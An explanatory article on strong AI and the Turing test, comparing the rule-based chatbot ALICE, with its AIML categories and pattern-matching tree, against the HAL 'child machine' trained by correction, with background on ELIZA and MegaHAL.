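# How close AI is to strong AI, and why the chatbots ALICE and HAL fell short of human conversation

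## Strong AI, chatbots and the Turing test

Strong AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is artificial intelligence that matches people across the general range of intellectual work. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats everyone. A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in text or speech. The two subjects have been linked since 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test based on typed conversation.

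Around 2000, two chatbots represented opposite approaches to building a machine that converses. Richard Wallace and more than 500 volunteers wrote ALICE's replies by hand. A company in Israel started HAL with little more than the alphabet and tried to teach it language the way parents teach an infant. Neither program could keep up an ordinary conversation with an adult.

### Two meanings of "strong AI"

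The phrase "strong AI" has an older meaning, and arguments about AI go wrong when people switch between its meanings. The older one comes from the philosopher John Searle (1980), who distinguished two views of what computers contribute to the study of the mind in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. On the first view, weak AI, a computer is a powerful tool for stating hypotheses about the mind precisely and testing them. On the second, strong AI, a computer with the right program "really is a mind" that literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them too. Searle had no objection to weak AI, but he rejected strong AI because he thought that following rules for manipulating symbols never amounts to knowing what the symbols mean.

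In Searle's sense, then, strong AI is a thesis about minds, and it can apply to a program that isn't clever. His main example came from Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about very short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could print the right answer, although the story never gives it, and some enthusiasts held that the program therefore understood the story. The program clearly lacked general ability, yet it was a candidate for strong AI as Searle defined the term. Conversely, a machine might do every kind of intellectual work as well as people do and, if Searle is right, understand none of it.

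Outside philosophy, "strong AI" now usually means general ability. In Slashdot's *Where's HAL 9000?* (2012), an anonymous contributor asked what had become of the quest for "a strong AI", meaning a machine capable of acting like a human. It is safest to use "strong AI" alone for general ability, and to add Searle's name when the question is whether a program has a mind.

### Turing's test and his forecast

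Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaced it with a game. He argued that if the answer depended on how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he considered absurd. In the game, an interrogator sits in a separate room from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and tries to work out from their typed answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. The woman tries to help, though insisting that she is the woman does little good because the man can type the same thing. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

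Later in the paper, Turing replaces the contest between the sexes with one between a computer and a man. Susan Sterrett has argued that these are two different tests. Wallace, in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E*, took up the distinction and preferred the first as an experiment because it provides a baseline for judging the machine, namely how often a lying man fools the interrogator. The second version became famous. In the Turing test as most people now understand it, an interrogator holds a text conversation and must tell a machine from a person. In the three-party form, the interrogator questions both at once, knowing that exactly one of them is a machine. In a looser two-party form, the interrogator talks to a single partner and decides whether it is human. The three-party form is harder for the machine because it always competes with a real person.

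Typing hides looks and voice, which Turing thought irrelevant to intellect, and lets the interrogator raise nearly any subject. In his sample questions, the player declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, claiming no gift for poetry, and takes 15 seconds to find the mating move in a chess position with three pieces. The player then takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is a hundred too low. A person might give such a slow, slightly wrong answer, and Turing remarked elsewhere in the paper that slow, inaccurate arithmetic would immediately give away a man pretending to be a machine.

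That remark belongs to an objection that Turing called very strong. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but works very differently from human thought, and it might fail the game for that reason alone. Turing answered that the objection need not worry anyone if a machine does manage to play well. On his account, then, passing the test would count for a great deal, even though failing it would count for rather little.

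Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. A billion binary digits is about 125 megabytes, about six thousand times the capacity of the Manchester computer that Turing used for comparison. He called this prediction a conjecture and added another, that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

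Turing gave the 70% figure as a forecast of how far machines would have come by about 2000, not as a pass mark, though people often misread it as one. A machine that only just met the forecast would still be correctly identified 70% of the time, while an interrogator who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Organisers of later contests nonetheless made fooling 30% of the judges the target. Jason Hutchens (1996), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, gave a stricter rule, under which the interrogator must do no better than chance. Wallace complained that the popular version of the test does not specify the share of wrong verdicts, the length of the conversation, or whether the interrogator knows that a machine is taking part. A claim that a program has "passed the Turing test" means little without those details.

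The forecast was right about hardware, since an ordinary home computer in 2000 had far more than 125 megabytes of disk space, but wrong about conversation. Treister-Goren and Hutchens, who made HAL, observed in *Creating AI* that the turn of the millennium had brought no true conversational system, and that no program had passed a test without restrictions on the topic. Wallace, who had every reason to present the results favorably, conceded that no computer had ever ranked above the human participants in the yearly contest that ALICE won.

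### ELIZA and the ELIZA effect

The programs that existed by then owed a good deal to ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* credits him with the first chatbot. He named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady, because a human "teacher" could keep improving the program's language. Its best-known set of rules imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats the patient's remarks and invites them to say more.

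*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) includes a sample conversation in which the user types, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here," and ELIZA replies, "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". The program changed "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", and dropped "Well" because it comes before a comma and is not one of the program's keywords. A little later, the user hopes to get along better with her mother, and ELIZA replies, "TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY". The word "mother" was probably enough to trigger this stock reply, whatever else the sentence contained.

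The program produced both replies by the same procedure. It scanned the input from left to right, looked up each word in a dictionary of ranked keywords, and used the highest-ranking one it found. Each keyword had its own templates for cutting a sentence into pieces and its own rules for building a reply from them. For example, "It seems that you hate me" fits a template that looks for any run of words, then "you", then any run of words, then "me". The third piece is "hate", which the rule inserts into a fixed frame to give "What makes you think I hate you". The program would have treated any other word in that place the same way, because the procedure does not use the meaning of "hate". When it found no keyword, the program printed an empty remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier. It answered the single word "Bullies", near the end of the sample conversation, with a question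 about the boyfriend.

Weizenbaum chose the role of therapist because it is one of the few in which a speaker can seem to know almost nothing about the world without looking foolish. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that patients themselves supply the knowledge, insight and reasoning they attribute to the psychiatrist.

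Weizenbaum had published ELIZA's workings expecting that readers who saw the procedure would stop being impressed and regard the program as a curiosity. Many did not, and Hutchens lists three reactions that disturbed Weizenbaum. Some practising psychiatrists believed ELIZA could grow into an almost fully automatic form of therapy. Users quickly became attached to the program, and Weizenbaum's own secretary demanded to be left alone with it. The belief also spread that ELIZA had demonstrated a general solution to the problem of getting computers to understand language.

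Computer scientists came to call this the ELIZA effect. *Three Play Effects*, a paper on how the surface of a program can mislead people about its insides, traces the term to users who saw something like a coherent dialogue and concluded that the software behind it must be very complex. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined the effect more broadly as people's tendency to read far more understanding than is warranted into words that a computer has strung together (reproduced in Harkness, 2017, *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review*). He gave the trivial example of someone who thinks a cash machine is grateful for a deposit because "THANK YOU" appears on its screen.

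The effect complicates any test that rests on human judgment, because the verdict depends on the judge as well as the machine. The Turing test still has some value, because an interrogator tries to catch the machine out, which the secretary was not doing with ELIZA. Wallace expected that an interrogator in Turing's original game would see through ELIZA nearly every time.

### ALICE, HAL and the Loebner Prize

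ALICE (Artificial Linguistic Internet Computer Entity) was a rule-based chatbot descended from ELIZA. People wrote its replies in advance, and the program chose among them by matching words in the input. Wallace estimated that ALICE had roughly 41,000 pairs of patterns and replies, compared with about 200 for the original ELIZA.

ALICE owed its fame to the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest that began in 1991 and rewarded the program its judges found most human-like. ALICE won in 2000, 2001 and 2004. Winning required beating the other programs, which is much easier than passing for a person. The International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that the programs at the 2001 contest were far too clumsy to fool the judges.

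Artificial Intelligence NV, a private company near Tel Aviv run by the entrepreneur Jack Dunietz, built HAL. The company followed a suggestion from the end of Turing's 1950 paper to build a "child machine", a simple program that can learn, and educate it instead of programming an adult mind. Anat Treister-Goren, a neurolinguist, trained HAL through typed conversations and bedtime stories, and by August 2001 the program was producing short sentences like those of an 18-month-old. Goldin (2001) reported in *Hal! When will you grow up?* that the company gave itself ten years to raise HAL into an "adult" that could pass the Turing test.

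Here, "HAL" without further description means the child machine of Artificial Intelligence NV. The company took the name from HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to Reuters' *Israeli Baby Computer Learning to Be an Adult* (2001). Two other chatbots have similar names. MegaHAL, described in *Introducing MegaHal* (Hutchens and Alder, 1998), is the easier to confuse with HAL because Hutchens wrote it before he became chief scientist at Artificial Intelligence NV. It was a separate program, which he entered in the Loebner contest. Ultra Hal had no link with the company. Robert Medeksza of Zabaware created it, and it won the Loebner Prize in 2007, as *Zabaware Wins 2007 Loebner Competition* (Stern, 2007) reported.

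### Two disputes

People who argue about these programs disagree first about what conversation shows. Treister-Goren and Hutchens held that free conversation on any subject is the most critical evidence of intelligence. Hutchens told Reuters that we already judge one another this way, since we take other people to be intelligent without knowing how their brains work. A doubter can reply in two ways. The first reply draws on the ELIZA effect: the machine may not have conversed well, and a generous listener filled the gaps. Longer tests and sharper interrogators can address that objection but not the second, which is Searle's, because he grants that the machine performs flawlessly and still denies that it understands. He argued that two systems could both pass the Turing test while only one of them understood anything.

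The other dispute is about how far AI still is from strong AI. In 1950 Turing predicted that within about fifty years a machine could hold its own in conversation for five minutes, and in 2001 Dunietz's company predicted that within ten years one could talk like an adult. Neither machine was built by the predicted date. Even if one had been, the distance to strong AI would still be uncertain, because a program might talk like a person and still be unable to do most of the mental work people do. Passing the Turing test would shorten the estimate by an amount that depends on how much else a machine must be able to do to converse well.

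## The case for written rules: how ALICE works

Richard Wallace built ALICE on the idea that casual conversation is much simpler than it seems. He argued that most of it is "stateless", meaning that a person can answer the last remark without remembering anything before it. He had relied on this himself as a boy with no interest in sports. When someone asked whether he had seen last night's game, he said, "No, who won?" When someone asked about a particular player, he said he had heard that the man's brother was a boxer. He thought politicians do much the same when they answer a question about schools with a memorized statement on education.

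Wallace acknowledged that courtrooms and classrooms call for more structured talk, and that anyone who asks a question has to remember it until the answer comes. But he thought people at a party rarely go beyond stimulus and response. If he was right, a program can make small talk without understanding it, as long as it has a large stock of replies and can quickly find a suitable one.

### Zipf's law and the 40,000 replies

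Anyone who writes 10,000 replies in advance has to know which 10,000 remarks people are most likely to make, and Wallace found out by putting ALICE on the web in November 1995. According to the New York Times' *Approximating Life* (2002), a profile of Wallace, visitors kept asking the same few questions, such as what ALICE's name was and where it lived. Wallace considered this knowledge ALICE's main advance on ELIZA.

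The visitors' remarks seemed to follow Zipf's law, a pattern linguists had found in word use. If you rank words by how often people use them, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank. The second word turns up about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. Wallace extended the law to whole remarks and concluded that a botmaster (his term for the person who writes and edits a chatbot's replies) should start with the most common remarks and work down.

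A rough calculation shows why this is attractive. Suppose visitors type a million different remarks whose frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly. Replies to the 1,000 most common remarks would cover about 52% of everything the visitors type. Each additional reply covers less, so replies to the top 40,000 remarks would cover about 78% of the input, and covering 95% would take nearly half a million.

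Wallace was more optimistic. The New York Times reported his estimate that about 40,000 replies would let ALICE respond to 95% of what people said to it. The estimate isn't absurd, because a single ALICE rule can cover many differently worded remarks. But the rules have to generalize for that many replies to be enough, and much of the program is designed to help them do so.

Wallace also published counts from ALICE's conversations. About 2,000 words accounted for 95% of the first words people typed. After a given first word, visitors used just under two different second words on average, and that number fell further with each later word. He compared these figures with the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that a speaker has about ten sensible choices at each point in a sentence, which gives about 10^20 possible sentences of up to 20 words. With 2,000 first words and two choices at each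 later word, there would be only about a billion sentences of 20 words.

However, Pinker estimated what people could sensibly say, while Wallace counted what they had typed to one program. An average like Wallace's also tends to be low in any finite record, because a first word that appears only once can be followed by only one word. His counts support a narrower claim, that strangers who talk to a chatbot tend to type the same things, but that was all he needed to build ALICE.

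He believed the broader one as well. In a 2002 Slashdot interview, *Alicebot Creator Dr. Richard Wallace Expounds*, he said that almost everything people had typed to the robot fell into about 45,000 categories, a tiny number next to all the things they might have said. He thought researchers had failed to master conversation because they assumed that people are complicated. Marvin Minsky, one of the pioneers of AI, told the New York Times that this idea of conversation was "basically wrong". He compared it to explaining a picture as paint on canvas in a frame, which is true but leaves out what the picture shows. He objected that ALICE had no knowledge of the world.

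### Categories

Wallace and his volunteers wrote ALICE's knowledge in AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language), which uses tags to label pieces of text, as web pages do. Its basic unit is the category, which contains a pattern that the program compares with the visitor's input, and a reply, which AIML calls a template. A category may also specify a context in which the reply applies.

A pattern can contain only words, spaces and the wildcards `_` and `*`, either of which can stand for one or more words. In an example from Abu Shawar and Atwell's *Chatbots* (2007), the pattern `10 DOLLARS` gets the reply "Wow, that is cheap." Without that category, the same input would match the looser pattern `10 *` and get "It is ten." Before looking for a match, the program removes punctuation from the input, splits it into sentences and puts everything in capitals, so that small differences in typing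 don't matter.

A reply can use a tag called srai to send a new sentence back to the start of the matching process, and the program answers that sentence instead. The simplest use is for synonyms. The categories for `HI`, `HOWDY` and `HOLA` all send back `HELLO`, and only the category for `HELLO` contains a greeting, so a botmaster who wants a different greeting has to change it in only one place.

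The same tag can break up a sentence. If a visitor types "Yes" followed by something else, ALICE answers the "Yes" and the remainder separately and joins the two replies. The tag can also correct mistakes. The pattern `YOUR A *` produces a remark about the difference between "your" and "you're", and the program then answers the corrected sentence. Four categories are enough to reproduce ELIZA's reaction to the word "mother". One matches the word on its own and asks to hear more about the family, and the other three match it at the beginning, middle or end of a sentence and redirect to the first. However, a careless botmaster can write two categories that redirect to each other forever. Wallace accepted this risk because the alternatives would have made AIML harder to learn.

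Two further tags let ALICE use context. One, called "that", compares a pattern with the last sentence of the program's previous reply. ALICE needs it to respond sensibly to a bare "Yes". If ALICE's last sentence was "Do you like movies?", a category with that context answers "Yes" with "What is your favorite movie?" Wallace used the same device to get ALICE through knock-knock jokes. After asking who is there, ALICE repeats whatever the visitor types and adds "who?" When its own last reply ended in "who", it answers "Ha ha very funny" to almost anything the visitor types, whether or not it is a joke.

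The other tag, "topic", groups categories that apply only while the conversation is on a certain subject. For instance, if the topic is cars and ALICE has no specific reply to a remark, it can ask what the visitor drives instead of changing the subject at random.

ALICE also stores values for each visitor separately, including the visitor's name and the person that "he" currently refers to, and can use them in later replies. In a category file that the ALICE A.I. Foundation (2011) released, the reply to "Who is Mark Twain?" stores "Twain" under "he". If the visitor then asks "Who is he?", ALICE inserts the stored name and answers "He is Twain, I think." It uses the last name stored under "he" and doesn't work out whom the pronoun refers to. Not every category stores a name. In the same file, the reply about Aristotle stores his, but the replies about Socrates don't. With those categories,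 a visitor who asked about Aristotle, then about Socrates, and then "Who is he?" would get an answer about Aristotle.

### How ALICE finds a match

ALICE stores its patterns as a tree so that it doesn't have to compare the input with every pattern in its tens of thousands of categories. Each branch carries one word or wildcard, and patterns that begin with the same words share the branches for those words. Wallace compared the tree to folders on a computer. For the pattern `WHO IS SOCRATES`, a folder called WHO contains a folder called IS, which contains a folder called SOCRATES, and the reply is a file in the last one.

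The program starts at the root of the tree with the first word of the input. At each node, or branching point, it proceeds in a fixed order:

1. If the node has an underscore branch, the program tries that first. It lets the underscore absorb one word, then two, and so on, and checks each time whether the rest of the input matches anything further along.
2. If that fails, it looks for a branch with exactly the next word of the input and follows it with the remaining words.
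3. If that fails too, it tries the star branch, which absorbs words in the same way as the underscore.
4. If nothing works, it goes back to the previous node and tries the next option there. Programmers call this backtracking.

The search stops as soon as the program reaches the end of a pattern with no words left over. To account for context, the program adds its own last sentence and the current topic to the end of the input and matches the result as one path. A category that doesn't specify a context has a star in those places. Since the program tries exact words before stars, it chooses a reply written for a particular context over a general reply to the same words.

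The order of the steps determines which pattern the program selects. This is usually the longest matching pattern, which is how Abu Shawar and Atwell described the search, but not always. Suppose a botmaster writes a category for the exact sentence "I love my mother" in a tree that also contains `_ MOTHER`. The new category will never apply, because the program tries the underscore first and finds a match. The underscore therefore suits rules that should override all others, while the star suits rules that should apply only when there is no better match.

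A tree with just four categories is enough to follow a question from start to finish.

| Pattern | What the program does |
|---|---|
| `_ MOTHER` | Goes back to the root with `MOTHER` |
| `DO YOU KNOW WHO * IS` | Goes back to the root with `WHO IS` and the words that the star absorbed |
| `WHO IS SOCRATES` | Gives one of five replies about Socrates |
| `*` | Gives a random default reply |

A visitor types "Do you know who Socrates is?", which the program turns into `DO YOU KNOW WHO SOCRATES IS`. At the root, the program tries the underscore. It matches the underscore to DO, but the next word is YOU, not MOTHER. It then matches the underscore to DO YOU, but the next word is KNOW. It keeps adding words to the match until none are left, then returns to the root.

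Next the program finds the exact word DO, then YOU, KNOW and WHO. No branch at that point is labeled SOCRATES, but a star branch matches the word. The next branch matches IS, which ends both the input and the pattern. The category's reply is an instruction to rewrite the question, so the program puts the word matched by the star after `WHO IS` and starts again at the root with `WHO IS SOCRATES`. The underscore again fails to match, and the exact words WHO, IS and SOCRATES lead to the answer. The ALICE A.I. Foundation's file has five replies at this point, and the program picks one at random. One describes Socrates as an incompetent defense attorney, and another reads "Socrates (469-399BCE), Greek philosopher".

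If the visitor had asked "Do you know who won the game?", the program would have followed the same branches as far as WHO. The star there could match WON, WON THE, or WON THE GAME, but the word IS would never come next. The program would have backed up node by node to the root, where the last pattern accepts anything, and given a default reply.

Rewriting lets ALICE answer many questions with few categories. The rule for "Do you know who X is?" works for Aristotle, Mark Twain and everyone else in the file. If the file covers 300 people and visitors have ten ways of asking about each, a plain list of questions and answers would need 3,000 entries. ALICE needs 300 categories for the people and nine more to turn the other phrasings into the simplest one.

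The tree also makes the search fast. Wallace reported that most searches involve very little backtracking. This is partly because the program seldom has much to choose from once it is past the first few words of a pattern. In *Program AB Optimizations*, Wallace (2013) reported that ALICE had 98,901 categories, stored in a tree of 613,051 nodes. More than 493,000 of these nodes had only one branch. Many of them only represented unspecified contexts, but after Wallace compressed those away, about 204,000 of the remaining 227,000 nodes still had a single branch.

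### Targeting and default replies

Wallace found that people are bad at guessing what visitors will ask a chatbot. He preferred to find new categories by reading the records of past conversations, a method he called targeting. If an input matched a pattern only through a wildcard, ALICE had no specific reply for it, so the input was a candidate for a new category.

Software helps by collecting the inputs that matched each wildcard pattern and proposing a slightly more specific pattern for them. If the old pattern consists of some words followed by a star, the new one adds the next word of the input before the star. For example, "I need help installing Linux" matches `I NEED HELP *`, so the software would suggest `I NEED HELP INSTALLING *`. If the star matched only one word, the suggested pattern is the whole input with no wildcard. The botmaster then writes a reply, skips the suggestion or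 deletes it.

Zipf's law justifies this. If one visitor has typed a sentence, another may well type it later, and the sentences that appear most often in the records are the ones to deal with first. Wallace called the process supervised learning, but the program only makes suggestions, and a person decides what ALICE should say and writes it down.

In the meantime ALICE still has to say something, so it uses default replies, some of them fairly specific. If a visitor's message begins "I need help", ALICE answers, "Can you ask for help in the form of a question?" Wallace pointed out that this works equally well whether the visitor needs help with installing Linux or with a troubled marriage. It also encourages the visitor to rephrase the request as a question, which the program is more likely to recognize. Another category matches a request for a sonnet and gives, word for word, the refusal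 that Turing wrote for his imaginary machine in 1950.

When no other pattern matches, ALICE falls back on one that consists of a single star. Wallace acknowledged that this pattern usually matches a significant share of what people type. Its replies are mostly questions that steer the conversation back to subjects ALICE has categories for, such as the visitor's age or favorite movie. He once had ALICE open conversations with about 40 lines of this kind and measured how long people stayed. The question about the favorite movie led to the longest conversations on average, and a question about the causes of World War I did worst. He later lost the data, so the result is only anecdotal, but it fits his view that writing for ALICE is more like writing drama than programming.

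By about 2002, when ALICE had 41,000 categories, the average conversation had grown from three or four exchanges to 20, according to the New York Times. AbuShawar and Atwell (2015), in *ALICE Chatbot*, described ALICE's approach as "size over sophistication". ALICE relies on having many rules and doesn't analyze the grammar or meaning of a sentence. They took this approach further by writing software that produced 1,153,129 categories from the British National Corpus, a large collection of written and spoken English.

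By 2013, ALICE had more than twice the 45,000 categories that were supposed to cover almost everything. Zipf's law would lead us to expect this growth, because rare remarks never run out. Wallace had already offered another explanation in 2002, in Slashdot's *Dr. Richard Wallace, part 3*, where he compared language to a cloud that changes shape while you point at it. News, names and expressions keep changing, so he thought botmasters might never be out of work.

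### What Wallace claimed for ALICE

When asked whether ALICE passes the Turing test, Wallace borrowed a phrase from Abraham Lincoln and said that it does, for some of the people some of the time. He divided its visitors into three groups. Between 10% and 20% were abusive, and 60% to 80% were average users, some of whom talked to ALICE for hours, in conversations of up to 800 exchanges. The rest were critics and computer experts, who knew roughly how the program worked and were disappointed much more often. Wallace told them that calling ALICE poor AI is like calling soap operas poor drama, which may be true by academic standards, but people still watch them.

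Long conversations are weak evidence that ALICE passed for a person, because plenty of people will spend hours with something they know to be a machine, as ELIZA's users did. Wallace conceded that when a visitor types "I think you are really a person", nobody can tell whether the visitor believes it or just wants to see what ALICE will say. The New York Times reported that users who came across ALICE without knowing it was a robot had always taken it for a human, but gave no numbers. But in an experiment in China, which Abu Shawar and Atwell summarized, students knew only that they would be chatting with a partner who would help them with their English, and most of them soon realized that the partner was a program. "Some of the people" is a fair description of the evidence, though these people were not interrogators comparing ALICE with a human being.

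Wallace said that ALICE works on the same principle as Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. He called ALICE's categories a kind of operator's manual for the room, and he did not claim that the program understands anything. Searle used the example to show that such programs lack understanding, but Wallace concluded that people lack it too, most of the time. He told Slashdot that the mind might be 99% automatic machinery, or far more, and he based his confidence on how few categories were needed to cover what people typed to ALICE. But two people can type the same sentence for quite different reasons, so the number of different sentences is weak evidence of how much thought went into them.

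His practical argument was stronger. He doubted that a child machine would remove the need for human editors. Many visitors deliberately fed ALICE false information, and a machine that learned from the public would learn it too unless someone removed it. In Roblimo's *Dr. Richard Wallace, part 2*, another installment of the 2002 interview, he said that learning "all comes down to editing". He proposed funding two projects at the same time, one to build a learning machine and one to write AIML with 50 botmasters. Without specifying the goal, he predicted that the botmasters would reach it first and that the other team would do nothing but write reports.

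## The case for teaching a machine like a child: how HAL works

Wallace's remark that learning comes down to editing describes HAL's education quite well. Anat Treister-Goren typed to the program every day and corrected its replies. A new category in ALICE improves the reply to one kind of remark, but Treister-Goren and Jason Hutchens wanted each correction to change a general model of language, so that HAL would also do better with sentences nobody had corrected.

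According to Treister-Goren and Hutchens, AI researchers had assumed that fixed rules of grammar could capture a language. They built those rules into their programs along with a database of facts, but the resulting systems could discuss only one narrow subject. Treister-Goren and Hutchens blamed the influence of the linguist Noam Chomsky, whose theory implied that children have an innate capacity for language and that hearing speech activates it. Chomsky's ideas had displaced those of behaviorists such as the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who thought people learn language like any other skill, through imitation, reinforcement (consequences that make a behavior more likely) and gradual progress toward adult speech. Turing's idea of a child machine fits this older view, and as far as Treister-Goren and Hutchens knew, nobody had seriously tried to build one.

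The best argument HAL's developers gave was that nobody understands how the brain acquires language, so programmers who write the rules in advance also write in their own mistakes. They thought it safer to assume very little, let the program learn, and see where it failed. To do this, the company's research department built a learning program and gave it as a black box to the training department, which taught it and reported which of a child's learning abilities it seemed to lack. The researchers then tried to add those abilities.

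A child machine's progress can also be measured against that of children. Specialists in child language know roughly how many words children produce at each age and how long their utterances are. These norms can show how far a program has come, while a contest shows only that every program fails to pass for an adult. They can also reveal uneven performance. Treister-Goren and Hutchens pointed out that a chatbot might produce sentences as complex as a five-year-old's but use pronouns no better than a nine-month-old.

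Hand-written grammars had been disappointing, which was a reason to doubt them but did not show that reward and correction would do better. Part of the criticism also does not apply to ALICE, because it contains no grammar.

### MegaHAL, a program that babbles

Hutchens had already written MegaHAL, a program that learned from text. It uses a Markov chain, a model that predicts the next item in a sequence from only the last few items. The version Hutchens described in 1996 uses the last two words. The program reads a large amount of text and records how often each word follows each pair. If "the cat" occurs ten times, followed six times by "sat" and four times by "ran", the program will continue "the cat" with "sat" 60% of the time. If it picks "sat", it looks up the pair "cat sat" and chooses the next word in the same way.

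Any three consecutive words in the output have therefore appeared together somewhere in the training text, so the output sounds right for a moment, but nothing keeps longer stretches coherent. Hutchens called this part of the program a babble generator, and he used keywords to make the babble resemble a reply. The program picks out the important words in the user's message, swaps some of them ("you" becomes "me"), and builds a sentence that contains as many of them as possible. The results were still odd. For example, when a user typed "hello there", MegaHAL answered, "Hi, are you going by that?" Hutchens entered MegaHAL in the 1996 Loebner contest for fun, expecting it to come last, and also used it as one module of HeX, his winning entry.

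By 1998 he had improved the steering. The version that Hutchens and Alder described has two Markov chains, one that predicts what comes next and one that predicts what came before. The program can therefore start from a keyword and build a sentence outward in both directions. It generates hundreds of candidates a second and displays the one in which the keywords are most surprising. The surprise of a word *w* after a sequence *s* is

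I(w|s) = −log₂ P(w|s)

where P is the probability that the model gives the word. A word with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10. Picking the highest score helps to keep the replies original, although a nonsensical reply can also be very surprising.

MegaHAL updated its chains with whatever people typed, and sometimes it seemed to have learned a fact. One user told it that Roentgen discovered X-rays, then asked who discovered them, and got the sentence back. The program had only stored a sequence of words, and the question happened to contain the right keywords to retrieve it. A clergyman spent hours teaching MegaHAL about the love of Jesus but kept getting blasphemous replies. He couldn't tell the program that a reply was bad, because it treated everything he typed as more text to imitate. Hutchens and Alder wrote that MegaHAL mostly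 produced gibberish and that people remembered the lucky exceptions.

### HAL's two models

HAL had the separate reinforcement channel that the clergyman needed, which carried the trainer's approval and disapproval. Its language channel carried only typed characters, so HAL had no access to pictures, sounds or objects.

HAL used two statistical models. The first estimated how likely each possible symbol was to come next, given the symbols before it. Engineers now train language models on the same task. The second used HAL's past output and the trainer's reactions to estimate which output was most likely to earn approval. HAL looked for a reply that balanced the two. It needed the second model to avoid babbling much as MegaHAL did, and without the first it would have no information about which characters belong together.

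Treister-Goren and Hutchens did not explain how HAL weighed one model against the other, and they said they could not disclose the details of the learning algorithms. They did describe how HAL extended its alphabet, which at first contained only the characters on a keyboard. HAL had no information that words exist. It could join two symbols into a longer one (a "chunk"), group two symbols into a class and treat them as interchangeable, or undo either step.

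The company kept its exact criteria secret, so the following example only illustrates how this might work. Suppose the trainer has often typed "my ball my doll", which is 15 symbols long, counting spaces.

1. HAL joins symbols that often occur side by side. It makes "ll" from two l's, "ba" from b and a, and then "ball" from "ba" and "ll". It can reuse "ll" to make "doll". Once "my" and the space after it have also become a chunk, HAL can write the 15 symbols as five.
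2. Both "ball" and "doll" follow "my", so HAL groups them into a class. If "book" later turns up in the same position, HAL can make another class out of "book" and the first class. Every class has exactly two members, but this one covers three words.
3. The trainer types "roll the ball". HAL now gives some probability to "roll the doll" as well, although it has never received that phrase.
4. The trainer rejects "roll the doll". HAL replaces the class with plain "ball" after "roll the", and keeps the class after "my".

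Chunks help because they let the first model use more of the past. A model that looks back two symbols has only two letters to go on at first, but later it may have two whole words. Classes help with rare words, since whatever HAL has learned about "ball" also applies to "doll". HAL had to create a new symbol to find out whether it was useful, so it needed the undo operation. The limit of two members made undoing easy. To undo a chunk, HAL split it in half, and to undo a class, it put back the symbol the class had replaced.

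Hutchens had published one way of finding chunks before he joined the company, though HAL may have used a different one. In *Finding Structure via Compression* (1998), Hutchens and Alder trained a model on 3.5 megabytes of Sherlock Holmes stories and measured its uncertainty about each next character as entropy, the average surprise the model expects. Entropy is low in the middle of a word, where few letters are plausible, and jumps at the start of a new word, where many are. The program cut the text wherever entropy rose above half its maximum, which for the 128 ASCII characters is about the uncertainty of a choice among 11 equally likely characters.

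The most common pieces were "the", "a", "of", "to" and "and", each with the space that follows it. The method also produced a lot of rubbish. The two discarded 66,821 of the 70,171 different pieces because they occurred ten times or fewer, and most of the remaining 3,350 were English words. When they removed the spaces and punctuation and put everything in capitals, the program still found "POLICE" and "HAVEBEEN", but it found "REWAS" and "STO" as often as real words. So a program can discover many words from characters alone, but without spaces it makes a lot of mistakes, which is a good reason to give it a way to undo them and a trainer.

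### How the trainers corrected HAL

The trainer worked in what looked like an ordinary chat window, but she could edit HAL's messages. If a message went wrong, she backspaced to the last good character and typed a better ending. The screen showed accepted characters in blue, rejected ones in red, and added ones in green.

Suppose HAL typed "ball night" and the trainer wanted "ball park". She would delete "night" and type "park". HAL would receive a reward for the blue part, "ball", and a punishment at the point where blue changed to red. The green letters, "park", would give it an example to learn from. This is much more informative than calling the whole reply bad, because it shows where the mistake began. It is also far more precise than the correction a parent gives a child.

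"Reward" and "punishment" therefore had a narrow technical meaning. Chen (2001) wrote in the BBC report *Computer babbles like a baby* that the trainer praised HAL's correct responses, and the transcripts contain lines such as "you're so smart hal". But HAL received typed praise as ordinary text, and the trainer rewarded it by leaving its words unchanged. Treister-Goren and Hutchens considered punishment the more useful signal, since nothing prompts a program to change if it receives only approval.

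By 2001 the company had built two major versions of HAL. The first established what "age" the program could reach, and the trainers then took the second as far as they could by teaching alone. They got much further than the researchers had thought possible. HAL could learn half a dozen words from a single page of dialogue.

### Fifteen months old

The company's main evidence was a report by an outside psycholinguist. She read an unedited transcript of HAL talking with its trainer and concluded that it conversed like a 15-month-old. HAL produced ten words: "mommy", "daddy", "ball", "block", "bunny", "birdy", "dolly", "juice", "hal" and "byebye". It also babbled, turning "ba" into "baba". Its mean length of utterance, a standard measure of how much a child says at a time, was 1.5.

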